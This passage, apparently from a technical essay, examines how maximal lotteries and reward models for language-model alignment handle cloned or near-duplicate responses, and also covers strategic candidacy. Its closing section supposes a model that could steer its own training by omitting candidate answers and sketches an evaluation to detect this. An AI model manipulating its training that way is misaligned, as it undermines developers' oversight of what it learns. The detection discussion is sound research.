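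The same paper also proves that randomness is essential, since no rule that only selects a set of winners can satisfy both properties under the paper's conditions. Its second characterisation replaces composition consistency with the weaker cloning consistency but also requires that a Condorcet winner win.

Brandl and Brandt have since extended the theorem to elections with a finite number of voters. They still assume infinitely many possible alternatives, and they report that uniqueness can fail without this assumption. This matters a little for language models because the number of texts up to a given length is finite, so other rules might also satisfy both properties. Brandl and Brandt note, however, that such rules can select only approximately maximal lotteries. The proof that maximal lotteries are immune to clones works for any finite pool.

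### Copies that are worse than the original

A model's extra versions of an answer may be worse than the first. Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues prove in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that such copies are harmless if they are *weak clones*, meaning that each does no better than the original against any opponent, including the original itself and the other copies. They were writing about leaderboards of AI models, where a developer can release many minor variants of one model.

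The theorem applies to *robust lotteries*, which maximise the worst-case result over a range of possible margins, such as those of different groups of users. With only one set of margins, a robust lottery is a maximal lottery, and the proof is simple. Suppose a maximal lottery gives some probability to weak clones of a response. Moving that probability to the original cannot make the lottery do worse against any response, so the lottery stays maximal. It now gives the clones no probability, so it is also maximal over the pool without them.

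For example, suppose there is a clumsy version of b that gets 30% support against a, 55% against c and 25% against b. The original b gets 40% against a, 70% against c and, by definition, 50% against itself. The clumsy version does worse than b against every response, so adding any number of copies of it doesn't change the lottery.

Under Borda, eight tied copies of this clumsy version raise b's summed margin to 4.2, so b wins over a at 2.8 and c at −0.6. If the eight copies had been as good as the original, a would have won. The clumsy copies help b because b beats each of them, and each win adds to its sum. In an example by Berker and colleagues, a single copy overturns a clear majority. Of 100 voters, 62 prefer a to b, but if everyone ranks a copy of b just below b, b wins by 138 Borda points to 124. A maximal lottery gives a all the probability with or without the copy.

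The result from Khalaf and colleagues covers inferior copies, which ordinary clone invariance does not. It leaves out a copy that beats the original while having the same margins against everything else, a case that cloning consistency covers. Each result therefore applies to some copies that the other does not, although Khalaf and colleagues call theirs strictly stronger than ordinary clone invariance.

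### What a proposer can still influence

Cloning consistency compares two pools that differ only in the number of clones. In practice, a developer usually generates a fixed number of responses, so extra copies of one answer leave less room for others. Suppose a policy answers b 90% of the time and a and c 5% each. A sample of ten responses will contain no c about 60% of the time. About a quarter of the time, it will contain both a and b but no c, and the equilibrium over that sample gives a all the probability. This happens because c is missing, which cloning consistency does not prevent or correct. The extra copies of b in the pool have no effect of their own, since a pool with one a and 999 copies of b has the same equilibrium as a pool with one a and one b.

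The proposer also controls which wordings are available. Suppose people would prefer b with an added caveat, but the proposer generates only versions without it. If the two kinds of wording are exact clones, meaning they have the same win rates against a and c, then b still gets probability 1/2 and the probabilities of a and c don't change. But everyone who receives b gets a worse version, without the caveat.

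Two wordings of the same answer are exact clones only if they have equal margins against every other answer. The margins will differ if people react differently to length or tone, as they may. Even if people judged two wordings identically, a preference model trained on limited data could estimate different margins for them. Weak-clone invariance still applies if one wording is at least as good as the other in every comparison. Neither result applies if one wording does better against a and the other does better against c.

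## Why near-duplicates are not covered by the guarantee

The proof that maximal lotteries are immune to clones assumes that the clones have exactly equal margins, which two wordings of one answer will rarely have. It doesn't limit how far the lottery can move when the margins differ slightly. Researchers have defined a slight difference by how people vote and by how similar the texts are, and these definitions can classify the same pair differently.

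### Measuring how close two responses are

*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines two measures of how far a pair of candidates is from being perfect clones, both based on voters' rankings. Two candidates are perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, which is Tideman's condition for a pair. The first measure, α, is the share of voters who don't rank the pair next to each other. The second, β, is the average number of swaps between neighbouring candidates needed to bring the pair together in a voter's ranking. Both are zero for perfect clones.

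The measures differ when a few voters rank the pair far apart. Suppose nine of ten voters rank two candidates side by side, and the tenth ranks one first and the other last out of a hundred. Then α is only 0.1, but β is 9.8, because the tenth ranking needs 98 swaps.

Closeness in rankings implies closeness in margins. A voter treats x and y differently against an outsider z only by ranking z between them, and each such voter adds at most 2/n to the gap, where n is the number of voters. So for every outsider z,

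|M(x, z) − M(y, z)| ≤ 2α,

and the gaps over all outsiders add up to at most 2β. The reverse does not hold. In the earlier political example, everyone ranks the neutral answer between the left-wing and right-wing ones, so α is 1, but the two answers have equal margins against the neutral one.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define near-duplicates using the responses themselves. They represent each text by an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from it, and treat two texts as near-duplicates if their embeddings are a short distance apart. They relate this distance to people's preferences by assuming that each person's rewards for two texts differ by at most a fixed constant times the distance between them.

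### Three hard cases

Suppose everyone thinks b′ is a slightly better wording of b. If nobody ranks another answer between them, α and β are both zero, since rankings do not record how strong a preference is. The two are then exact clones, and b′ takes all of b's share.

Suppose the better wording, b′, also wins over one person in a hundred when compared with a, and one in a hundred when compared with c. In the example with three answers, the margin of a over b′ is then 0.18, and the margin of b′ over c is 0.42. The lottery becomes 0.35 for a, 0.5 for b′ and 0.15 for c. The improvement leaves b's total at exactly a half and moves probability from c to a, because a's share depends on how well b′ does against c.

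The distance measure is poorly suited to unanimous preferences between near-duplicates. If choices change gradually with distance, the share of people who prefer b′ to b must approach one half as the distance between the texts shrinks. Procaccia and colleagues assume noisy annotators, who would split almost evenly over a tiny improvement, so annotators who reliably notice the improvement violate the assumption.

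Reward models can also get such a pair wrong. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, place two candidates very close together in embedding space and let every voter prefer the same one. They prove that the fitted reward can still rank the other one higher, even if the reward model is a polynomial of any fixed degree. The pair adds almost the same amount to the training loss whichever way the model ranks it, so comparisons between distant candidates determine its ranking.

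When two texts differ only by the word "not", people who like one will often dislike the other, so α will usually be large if there are other answers to rank between them. But embeddings may place the two texts close together. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One model gave a similarity of 0.82 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation. Eight of nine models put the negation closer, and the other had a tie.

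Cao also tested a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When people judged a pair very dissimilar, the models put the first sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner 99% of the time. For the pairs that people judged most similar, the models still put the negation closer about 23% of the time. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), which used a different embedding model, two long sentences that were identical except for the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 when one was negated.

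The opposite problem arises when everyone ranks two very different texts next to each other. If a prompt asks what to do at the weekend, everyone might rank visiting a museum next to going to a concert. The two answers would then be perfect clones, but their embeddings would be far apart.

| Pair | Closeness in rankings | Closeness in text | Exact clones for a maximal lottery? |
|---|---|---|---|
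| A better wording that everyone ranks next to the original | Perfect | High | Yes |
| An answer and its negation | Usually low | Often high | Only if their margins happen to match |
| Unlike answers that everyone ranks side by side | Perfect | Low | Yes |

Since a maximal lottery depends only on margins, similarity between texts matters to Nash learning only so far as it predicts similar margins.

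### Delemazure's impossibility theorem

A voting rule is independent of approximate clones, in Delemazure's strong sense, if removing either member of a close pair leaves the outcome unchanged, except that if the removed member was the winner, the other member wins instead. Delemazure proves that no rule that follows the majority when there are only two candidates can satisfy this for any α above zero. The proof uses three candidates, unrelated to the three answers in the running example.

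| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| k | a, b, c |
| k | c, b, a |
| 1 | a, c, b |

Every voter ranks b and c side by side, so they are perfect clones. All but the last voter rank a and b side by side, so for that pair α is 1/(2k + 1), which is as small as one likes for large k. Each possible winner leads to a contradiction:

- If a wins, removing a should make b win, but c beats b by one vote.
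- If b wins, removing b should make c win, but a beats c by one vote.
- If c wins, removing c should make b win, but a beats b by one vote.

The last two cases involve only perfect clones, so a rule that handles those correctly must elect a. It then fails on the near-clones a and b.

Under maximal lotteries, candidate a gets all the probability because it beats both b and c by a margin of 1/(2k + 1). If a is removed, c gets all the probability because it beats b by the same margin. With k = 500, this happens even though 1,000 of the 1,001 voters rank a and b next to each other.

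A proposer could use this in reverse by adding response a to a pool of b and c, where c is certain to win. If a were an exact clone of b, c would still win with probability 1. But a single voter ranks c between a and b, so a is not an exact clone, and adding it reduces c's probability to zero.

Delemazure considers the weaker requirement that removing at least one of the two near-clones leaves the outcome unchanged. The profile above meets it, since removing b changes nothing. But with four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting (the single transferable vote with one winner), Ranked Pairs and Schulze all fail it for every α above zero, even though these well-known rules are immune to perfect clones. With three candidates, Ranked Pairs and Schulze, which resolve majority cycles by the size of the margins, meet the requirement whenever they produce a single winner.

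Maximal lotteries can fail the weaker requirement even with three candidates. Let k + 1 voters rank a over b over c, k rank c over b over a, one rank b over c over a, and one rank c over a over b. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by one vote, so the lottery gives each a third. Again, only one voter ranks another candidate between a and b. Removing a makes b certain and removing b makes c certain, so the probability of c goes from a third to zero or one, depending on which is removed.

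Delemazure suggests studying randomised rules under a graded requirement, in which removing a near-clone may change a candidate's probability by at most some function of α. Random dictatorship, the rule that picks a random person's favourite, meets this requirement with α as the limit. Removing x affects only the people who ranked x first, and at most a share α of all voters then turn to someone other than x's near-clone. Maximal lotteries cannot meet the requirement with any limit that shrinks to zero as α does, because the first profile produces a change of 1 however small α is. But random dictatorship can pass over a Condorcet winner, and it requires people's first choices, which pairwise win rates do not generally reveal.

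### When the change is small

Halpern and colleagues state that approximate clones can affect a maximal lottery "even if the approximation is arbitrarily precise". Delemazure's profile is an example, but its margins shrink at the same rate as α. The 2k voters in the two large groups cancel out exactly, so the last voter decides every comparison. This fits the idea behind continuity in voting, which Brandl and Brandt describe as letting negligible groups do no more than break ties.

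Suppose the margins among the original responses stay fixed and their maximal lottery is unique. As a near-clone's margins approach those of the response it copies, the probabilities of all other responses approach their old values. This happens because the conditions for a maximal lottery change continuously with the margins, so a limit of maximal lotteries is maximal for the pool with an exact clone, where the other responses have their old probabilities. A close enough copy therefore barely changes those probabilities in any one such pool, but no single standard of closeness works for every pool.

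Suppose we add to the running example b′, a rewording of b that ties with it. b′ has 41% support against a, compared with 40% for b, and 69% against c, compared with 70% for b. Its margin is therefore 0.02 higher than b's against a and 0.02 lower against c. These small differences are enough to remove b from the lottery, which now assigns probability 0.328 to a, 0.517 to b′ and 0.155 to c.

The rewording b′ displaces b because the original lottery gives a twice the probability of c. Weighted by those probabilities, b′ gains 0.02 × 1/3 against a and loses only 0.02 × 1/6 against c. A rewording that was 0.02 worse against a and 0.02 better against c would not have entered the lottery.

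Dividing all three original margins by ten does not change the original lottery. Now 51% prefer a to b, 52% prefer b to c, and 53% prefer c to a. Suppose b′ does 0.015 better than b against a and 0.015 worse against c, a smaller difference than before.

| Margins of a over b, b over c, c over a | Difference between b and b′ | a | b and b′ together | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | No b′ in the pool | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
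| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.328 | 0.517 | 0.155 |
| 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | No b′ in the pool | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.278 | 0.667 | 0.056 |

The second rewording is closer to b than the first, but it shifts about ten times as much probability. If s is the factor that scales the original margins and δ is the difference between b and b′, the share of b′ is

0.6s / (1.2s − 2δ),

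as long as δ is below 0.2s. The result depends only on the ratio of δ to s. As δ approaches 0.2s, the share approaches three quarters. Beyond that point b′ beats both a and c, and the two wordings of b take everything. With the original margins, this would require a shift of ten percentage points in support. With the smaller ones, just over one point is enough.

One small margin can make the lottery fragile, even if the others are large. Khalaf and colleagues describe two groups of users comparing three AI models. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, all by 0.6. Spanish speakers agree, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by 0.6. If 49% of users speak English, model 3 beats model 1 by 0.012, and the lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of 0.495 each. At 51%, model 1 beats model 3 by 0.012 and gets all the probability.

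A near-duplicate can have the same effect as this change in the population. Suppose 49% of the population speaks English, and we add a variant of model 1 that ties with the original and does equally well against model 2, but leads model 3 by 0.012. Model 1 and its variant then receive all the probability, whereas model 1 alone had 0.495. The variant differs from the original by 0.024 in a single margin. The effect of a difference therefore depends on its size relative to the margins it could reverse.

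Sampling error alone can produce a difference as large as the one between b and b′. With 2,500 comparisons of a pair of responses, the estimated support for one of them has a standard error of about one percentage point, or 0.02 in margin.

These jumps affect win rates less than they affect probabilities. Suppose b′ ties with b, and its margins against everything else are within ε of b's. Then b′ can beat the old lottery by at most ε on average. In Delemazure's profile with 1,001 voters, a policy that kept answering c after a joined the pool would lose to a by 501 votes to 500. A developer who cares only about win rates can ignore such a loss, but the two policies never give the same answer, which matters if the developer cares which answers people receive.

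### Close pairs in real votes

Delemazure looked for approximate clones in 2,581 sets of rankings from an experiment with an AI mediator. In each set, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from their opinions on a topic. Perfect clones appeared in 943 sets, or 36.5%, compared with 17.3% when the rankings were random.

If all five people give the same ranking, every neighbouring pair counts as perfect clones, whatever the statements say. Many sets were close to that, so the result does not mean that over a third of the sets contained rewordings. Perfect clones are much rarer in larger electorates. Delemazure found none in 1,070 local elections in Scotland, although parties often put up several candidates. There were close pairs, and 99.4% of the pairs with α of at most 0.2 came from the same party.

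Delemazure then measured how often strong independence held for each rule. The statement data had 2,751 close pairs, meaning pairs that exactly four of the five people ranked side by side.

| Rule | Perfect clones | Close pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 1 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ranked Pairs | 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Plurality | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Borda | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The paper's caption describes these figures as the proportion of cases in which a rule breaks independence, but they are the proportion in which it satisfies independence. Instant-runoff voting and Ranked Pairs score 1 with perfect clones, where they can never break independence.

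Immunity to perfect clones seems to carry over partly to near-duplicates. Ranked Pairs fails for 17% of close pairs and Borda for 29%. In the Scottish elections, the figures are 6% and 16%.

Delemazure did not test maximal lotteries. With five voters and strict rankings, no two statements can tie, so maximal lotteries and Ranked Pairs both choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The two methods therefore succeed and fail on the same pairs unless a majority cycle prevents a Condorcet winner before or after the removal. The figure of 0.83 is probably a fair guide for pools with few cycles, but it is of little use for large pools of generated responses, where cycles may be more common.

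### Weighting responses by similarity

Procaccia and colleagues try to solve the problem for reward models, which are sensitive even to exact copies. They call a method robust to approximate clones if, for any pool and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one gives both responses rewards within δ of each other and changes no existing reward by more than δ. Standard reward learning fails this test because its ranking follows Borda scores.

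Their remedy gives each response a weight equal to the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. Their example uses a unit square as the response space, with responses at three of its corners.

| Response | Weight before | Weight after adding (0.9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

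The added response takes most of its weight from its neighbour at (1, 1), but the pair's total rises from 0.375 to 0.42 because the added response is closer than its neighbour to some of the other responses' territory. A proposer could therefore still gain some weight for an answer by spreading out its rewordings.

Training then multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses, and a penalty discourages very large rewards. The resulting rewards rank responses by their weighted average win rate. This method is provably robust to approximate clones if people's rewards change gradually with the distance between responses. The proof traces the effect of a new response through small changes in the weights, the set of responses and the win rates. To keep the change in rewards within δ, the new response has to be within a distance proportional to δ² of an existing one.

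The constant in that bound depends on the existing pool. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues state the requirement more strictly, with one distance that must work for every pool. If the distance may instead depend on the pool and the population, a maximal lottery also keeps outsiders' probabilities nearly fixed wherever it is unique and win rates change gradually with distance. This fails at ties, whereas the penalty in the weighted method always leaves a single solution.

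Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and also played three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

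One experiment used a set of 1,000 comparisons about food, art and romance, and another set that added "restaurants" as a near-copy of food. Averaged over 20 training runs, the standard method gave romance the highest reward on the first set and art the highest on the second. With the weighted method, the rewards barely changed.

The annotator types explain the switch. If annotators always follow their stated interests, 70% prefer romance to art, 70% prefer art to food, and 60% prefer food to romance. These preferences also form a majority cycle, and the maximal lottery gives romance 0.4, art 0.2 and food 0.4. Adding a second food topic gives art another topic to beat and romance another to lose to. If "restaurants" had exactly the same margins as food against romance and art, it would share the 0.4 with food.

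The case study shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this and note that ordinary answers to the prompt might not fall into such distinct categories.

### Who chooses the distance

Under the weighted method, an answer's influence depends on how much space it occupies in the embedding rather than how many copies of it the pool contains. Suppose the pool in the running example has one a, eight copies of b and one c. If the three answers occupy equal areas, the weights restore the tie between b and c that holds with one copy of each. But the weights work like the proportions in a comparison pool, which can put any of the three answers first, so the winner depends on how much space the embedding gives each answer.

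Halpern and colleagues make this objection in general terms, writing that users of the method must specify when responses count as close instead of detecting duplicates. The boundaries of the response space matter too. The main results of the Paris study use a cube in embedding space. Procaccia and colleagues point out that much of such a cube may not correspond to reasonable answers, so they repeated the analysis with a space closer to the observed responses. Romance still ranked first with and without the clones. This is reassuring for that example, but both analyses used the same embedding model.

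Changing the embedding could matter more. If an embedding puts "yes" and "no" at almost the same point, these opposite answers share one region's weight, while "it depends" gets a whole region's weight. The theorem's assumption would also fail, since people's rewards for "yes" and "no" can be far apart. Cao proposes giving more weight to the embedding dimensions that capture negation, but only for tasks where negation matters, so a distance that suits one task may not suit another.

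There is also a case for making the choice explicit. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) develops general axioms for such weights, and *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) applies them to feeds of posts. The second paper argues that having to supply a distance forces designers to quantify their assumptions. Outsiders can then inspect and dispute the distance, which is harder when the assumptions are hidden in how many variants of each answer a model wrote. But designers still choose the distance themselves rather than deriving it from people's votes.

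The weights do not transfer directly to Nash learning, because a maximal lottery depends on which responses are in the pool and on their margins. Giving b′ a smaller weight in the data would not keep it out of the lottery. Developers could instead merge nearby responses and average their margins. In the version of the example with small margins, merging b with b′ would give the merged answer a share of 0.57 instead of 0.67. But with nine copies of b′ for each b, the average would move toward b′ and raise the share to 0.65. The result would then depend again on the number of rewordings, which cloning consistency prevents for exact copies.

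## Strategic candidacy and whether the proposer gains by choosing the candidates

In the 2017 French presidential election, the centrist François Bayrou withdrew to help Emmanuel Macron reach the second round. The green candidate Yannick Jadot withdrew to help the socialist Benoît Hamon, who did not reach it. Lang, Maudet and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules*, give these as examples of *strategic candidacy*, in which candidates decide whether to stand based on how it affects the result. The theory is about people who care who wins, whereas a language model that proposes the candidate responses may not care about anything.

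### Candidates who decide whether to stand

*Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) proposed the standard model of strategic candidacy. Each potential candidate has preferences over who wins and ranks themselves first. Candidates decide whether to stand, and a voting rule picks a winner from those who do. The rule is *candidate stable* if no candidate gains by withdrawing when all the others stand.

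Ehlers and Weymark (2001), in *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice*, restate the main theorem with a shorter proof. It assumes at least three potential candidates, at least two voters, no candidates among the voters, and no limits on how voters may rank the candidates. The rule has to meet four conditions:

- It picks exactly one winner from any set of standing candidates.
- The result depends only on how voters rank the candidates who stand.
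- If all voters put the same standing candidate first, that candidate wins.
- It is candidate stable.

Any such rule has a dictator, a single voter whose favourite wins whenever all the potential candidates stand or all but one do.

If candidates can also vote, the unanimity condition has to ignore each candidate's preference for themselves, since two voting candidates would never agree on a first choice. A stronger kind of stability, under which no losing candidate can change the result by withdrawing, then implies that there is a dictator, who cannot be one of the candidates. Ordinary candidate stability isn't enough, as Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton show in a 1998 draft of *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* with a rule for three candidates who vote and one outside voter. If two candidates stand, the outsider picks the winner. If all three stand, the outsider only chooses the order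 of a two-round vote among the candidates. No candidate gains by withdrawing, and nobody is a dictator. Responses do not vote on each other, so the version of the result in which candidates don't vote is the relevant one for preference learning.

Candidates' motives play only a small part in the theorem. Suppose a losing candidate's withdrawal would change the winner from x to y. The rule ignores the preferences of candidates who don't vote, so the withdrawal would have the same effect if this candidate preferred y to x, and a candidate with that preference would gain by withdrawing. A stable rule must therefore keep the same winner whenever a loser withdraws, which is a condition on how the result depends on the pool.

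Any rule that follows the majority between two candidates breaks this condition in the three-answer cycle. If b wins when all three stand, c can make a the winner by withdrawing. In the same way, a can make b the winner if c wins, and b can make c the winner if a wins.

*New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2013) shows that if there is a Condorcet winner and the rule always elects it, nobody gains by leaving or joining any set of candidates that includes it. Even without a Condorcet winner, some rules always have a stable set of candidates, though it may not be the full set. Lang and colleagues (2025) prove this for Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise wins minus losses, when the number of voters is odd. The stable set they find has the same winner as the full set.

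### Maximal lotteries are not candidate stable

If the outcome is a lottery, a candidate can compare the expected value of standing with that of withdrawing. *Candidate stability and probabilistic voting procedures* (Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2006) proved that when candidates cannot vote, random dictatorships are the only unanimous rules under which no candidate ever gains by withdrawing, whichever candidates are standing. A random dictatorship picks one voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and elects that voter's favourite, so a candidate who withdraws only transfers their own chance of winning to other candidates.

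The theorem covers maximal lotteries because they give a lottery for every set of candidates, depend only on voters' preferences among those candidates, and elect a unanimous favourite with certainty. (If several lotteries are maximal, any fixed way of choosing one will do.) But they are not random dictatorships. With three voters and two candidates, a maximal lottery always elects the candidate with two supporters, while a random dictatorship gives the other candidate some probability if their one supporter has any chance of being the dictator. Under maximal lotteries, some candidate must therefore sometimes gain by withdrawing.

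The running example contains such a case. Suppose a, b and c are politicians, and a values a victory for a at 1, for b at 0.9 and for c at 0. If all three stand, the lottery's probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 give a an expected value of

1/3 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0 ≈ 0.78.

If a withdraws, b beats c and wins with certainty, which a values at 0.9. So a should withdraw.

The other two candidates can be in the same position. The table assumes that each values winning at 1 and a win by the candidate they like least at 0.

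| Candidate who withdraws | Winner after the withdrawal | Withdrawal pays if the candidate values that winner above |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | 0.67 |
| b | c | 0.60 |
| c | a | 0.25 |

Candidate c has the lowest threshold because c gives up only a one-in-six chance of winning.

Rodríguez Álvarez (2002), in an earlier version of *Candidate Stability and Probabilistic Voting Procedures*, distinguishes stability for every set of candidates from stability for one particular set. More rules satisfy the second condition, but maximal lotteries fail both, since every withdrawal in the table starts from the full set.

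This instability is the same defect as a failure of regularity, where adding one alternative makes another more likely. Under a regular rule, a withdrawal can only move the withdrawing candidate's probability to others, so no candidate who ranks themselves first gains by it. If a rule is not regular, some candidate x raises another candidate's probability by standing, as a does in the example by raising c's from 0 to 1/6. If x strongly dislikes that other candidate and is nearly indifferent among the rest, x gains by withdrawing. No rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner is regular, so every such rule is vulnerable to strategic withdrawal.

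### Candidates who care only about their clones

The impossibility theorem allows candidates to have any preferences that put themselves first, but Berker and colleagues restrict these preferences. In their game, the distance between two candidates is the size of the smallest clone group that contains both, minus one, and each candidate prefers winners that are closer to it. They use Tideman's definition of clones, and the rule always picks a single winner.

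One of their examples has twelve voters and four candidates, two of whom, a₁ and a₂, are clones.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a₁, a₂, b, c |
| 2 | a₂, a₁, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a₂, a₁ |
| 3 | c, a₂, a₁, b |

Under plurality voting, b wins with four first places. If a₂ withdraws, a₁ inherits two first places and wins with five. a₂ is at distance 1 from a₁ and distance 3 from b, so a₂ gains by withdrawing.

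Berker and colleagues prove that if a rule is independent of clones, standing is a dominant strategy, meaning that whatever the other candidates do, standing is at least as good as withdrawing. If w would win without candidate x, independence of clones ensures that when x stands, the winner still comes from the smallest clone group containing both w and x. The winner is therefore no further from x than w was.

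This argument extends to maximal lotteries. For any distance, the candidates within that distance of x form a clone group. Cloning consistency fixes the group's total probability as long as at least one member stands, so x cannot make a nearby winner more likely by withdrawing. If x is the only member standing, withdrawing makes the group's probability zero. Therefore x expects to do at least as well by standing as by withdrawing, however much x's satisfaction falls with distance.

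A dominant strategy can still be hard to recognise. The economist Shengwu Li calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative. The single transferable vote is independent of clones, but standing is not obviously dominant for a₁. If a₁ stands and b withdraws, c wins. If a₁ withdraws and the rest stand, the winner is a₂, whom a₁ prefers to c. A candidate who does not think through what the others will do might withdraw by mistake. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues add in *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) that even a candidate who understands the rule may withdraw for fear that supporters will blame them for a defeat.

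Composition consistency removes the difficulty by letting the election proceed in stages. The rule first chooses among clone groups, and then the members of the winning group decide whether to stand. By the time a₁ decides, the group of a₁ and a₂ has already won. If a₁ stands, the worst outcome for it is that a₂ wins, which is also the best outcome if it withdraws. Berker and colleagues compare this to a ballot that lists only parties, followed by a primary within the winning party.

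A maximal lottery also allows this procedure, because it is composition consistent. If b has two wordings that are exact clones, an organiser can first draw an answer, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and compare the wordings only if the draw selects b. When the candidates are responses rather than people, the benefit would go to outsiders, who could check the choice among answers without knowing how many wordings of b there are.

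The result does not cover the running example, where no two answers are clones. The smallest clone group containing any two of the three answers is the whole set, so each answer is assumed to be equally far from the other two. Candidate a's values of 0.9 for b and 0 for c conflict with that assumption, but they are reasonable if a and b share a goal that voters do not use to group them. Berker and colleagues acknowledge the opposite mismatch, in which all voters rank extremists from both sides last. The extremists are then clones, but neither would be pleased if the other won.

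### One body that controls the whole list

A proposer can leave out any candidate, while a candidate can withdraw only themselves, so the same preferences can lead the two to act differently. A proposer with a's values would remove c rather than a, because a would then be certain to win, which gives a value of 1 instead of 0.9.

Lang and colleagues classify strategic behaviour in elections by who acts. They call it strategic candidacy when the candidates themselves change the list of candidates, and candidate control or cloning when a chair or other third party does. A language model that generates responses is in the chair's position, since the responses do not choose whether to enter the pool.

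Parties are an intermediate case. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (Cechlárová and Schlotter, 2026) studies elections in which each party has several potential candidates and must nominate exactly one. It examines how hard it is to determine whether a nominee will win whomever the other parties nominate. For Borda's rule there is a fast method. For Ranked Pairs the problem is coNP-complete even with two potential candidates per party, so there is probably no fast method that works in all cases. For a maximal lottery the test is simple, because a nominee is certain to win only if it beats every potential nominee of the other parties.

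An answer is like a party, and its possible wordings are like the party's potential nominees. Suppose a policy always includes all three answers but can word b in three ways. The first row below has the usual margins.

| Wording of b | Support against a | Support against c | Lottery for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 70% | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |
| Better | 55% | 70% | 0, 1, 0 |
| Poor | 40% | 45% | 0, 0, 1 |

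If b is worded well, it beats both a and c and gets all the probability. If it is worded poorly, c beats both a and b. The policy that proposes responses can therefore make b certain or impossible through its choice of wording, even when all three answers are among the candidates. Real parties would compete to nominate good candidates, but here a single policy nominates for all three answers.

In *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) study a single manipulator who can clone any candidate. In one of their examples, an electronics website asks customers to vote for their two favourite cameras. If 60% rank Sony over Nikon over Kodak and the rest have the opposite ranking, everyone votes for Nikon and it wins. If the list has two similar Sony models, the 60% vote for both, and a Sony wins. The paper also mentions software agents that vote on joint plans and can easily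 produce minor variations of a plan, and a language model is in a similar position to these agents.

Cloning helps a manipulator because voters will predictably rank a clone next to the original. With an entirely new candidate, the manipulator would have to find out what voters think. Under a maximal lottery, exact clones cannot raise an answer's total probability, so a manipulator has to omit answers, add new ones or add inexact copies. All of these require knowing the margins. For example, someone who wants a to win and omits b instead of c makes c win.

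### Influence with and without intent

Elkind and colleagues count cloning as successful if the manipulator's preferred candidate would not have won without it, but one of that candidate's clones wins afterwards with at least a chosen probability. If the manipulator had no preferred candidate, the clones would have the same effect on the result, but the cloning could not be called successful or unsuccessful.

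Two elections show that adding a similar candidate can split the vote, whether or not anyone plans it. Nicolaus Tideman, who later defined clones, ran for class treasurer at the age of 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, expecting her to split Michelle's vote, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. In 1969, two Canadian cities that were about to merge held a referendum on a new name. Lang and colleagues recount that officials took suggestions from residents, including "Lakehead" and "The Lakehead". These two split the vote, and "Thunder Bay" won.

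A proposer has *structural influence* if the result depends on which responses it generates. It has *intentional influence* if it generates or omits responses because of their effect on the result. The running example shows only structural influence. If a policy rarely answers c, perhaps because c was rare in the text it learned from, c may be missing from the pool and a may win.

A procedure can exclude a response without anyone intending it. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes a property of maximal lotteries called stationarity. If two responses are drawn from the lottery and a random person chooses between them, the chosen response has the same distribution as the lottery, because every response the lottery uses ties on average with another draw from it. A policy that always answers a is also stationary, since both draws are a. Repeating the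 procedure would keep yielding a, although 80% of people prefer c to a.

Self-play training does not reward a policy for narrowing the pool either. In the method of Swamy and colleagues, the rewards are win rates within a batch, so they always average one half. A policy that always gives answer *a* gets the same average as one that follows the full lottery. Controlling the pool therefore benefits only someone who cares which answer people receive.

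A developer could act much like the campaign manager in the cloning model, by telling the proposing model never to give answer c, or by trying several sampling settings and keeping the one under which a wins. The developer's instructions and records of discarded runs would be good evidence of intent.

A model that understood its training could in principle steer it on purpose, but a missing answer is not evidence of this, since a small pool will often lack a rare answer by chance. Better evidence would be that the omissions change when their consequences change. Evaluators could describe a population's preferences in the prompt and ask for a pool of candidate answers, using two versions of the description:

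| | Original preferences | Reversed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% prefer a | 60% prefer b |
| b against c | 70% prefer b | 70% prefer c |
| c against a | 80% prefer c | 80% prefer a |
| Omission that makes a win | c | b |

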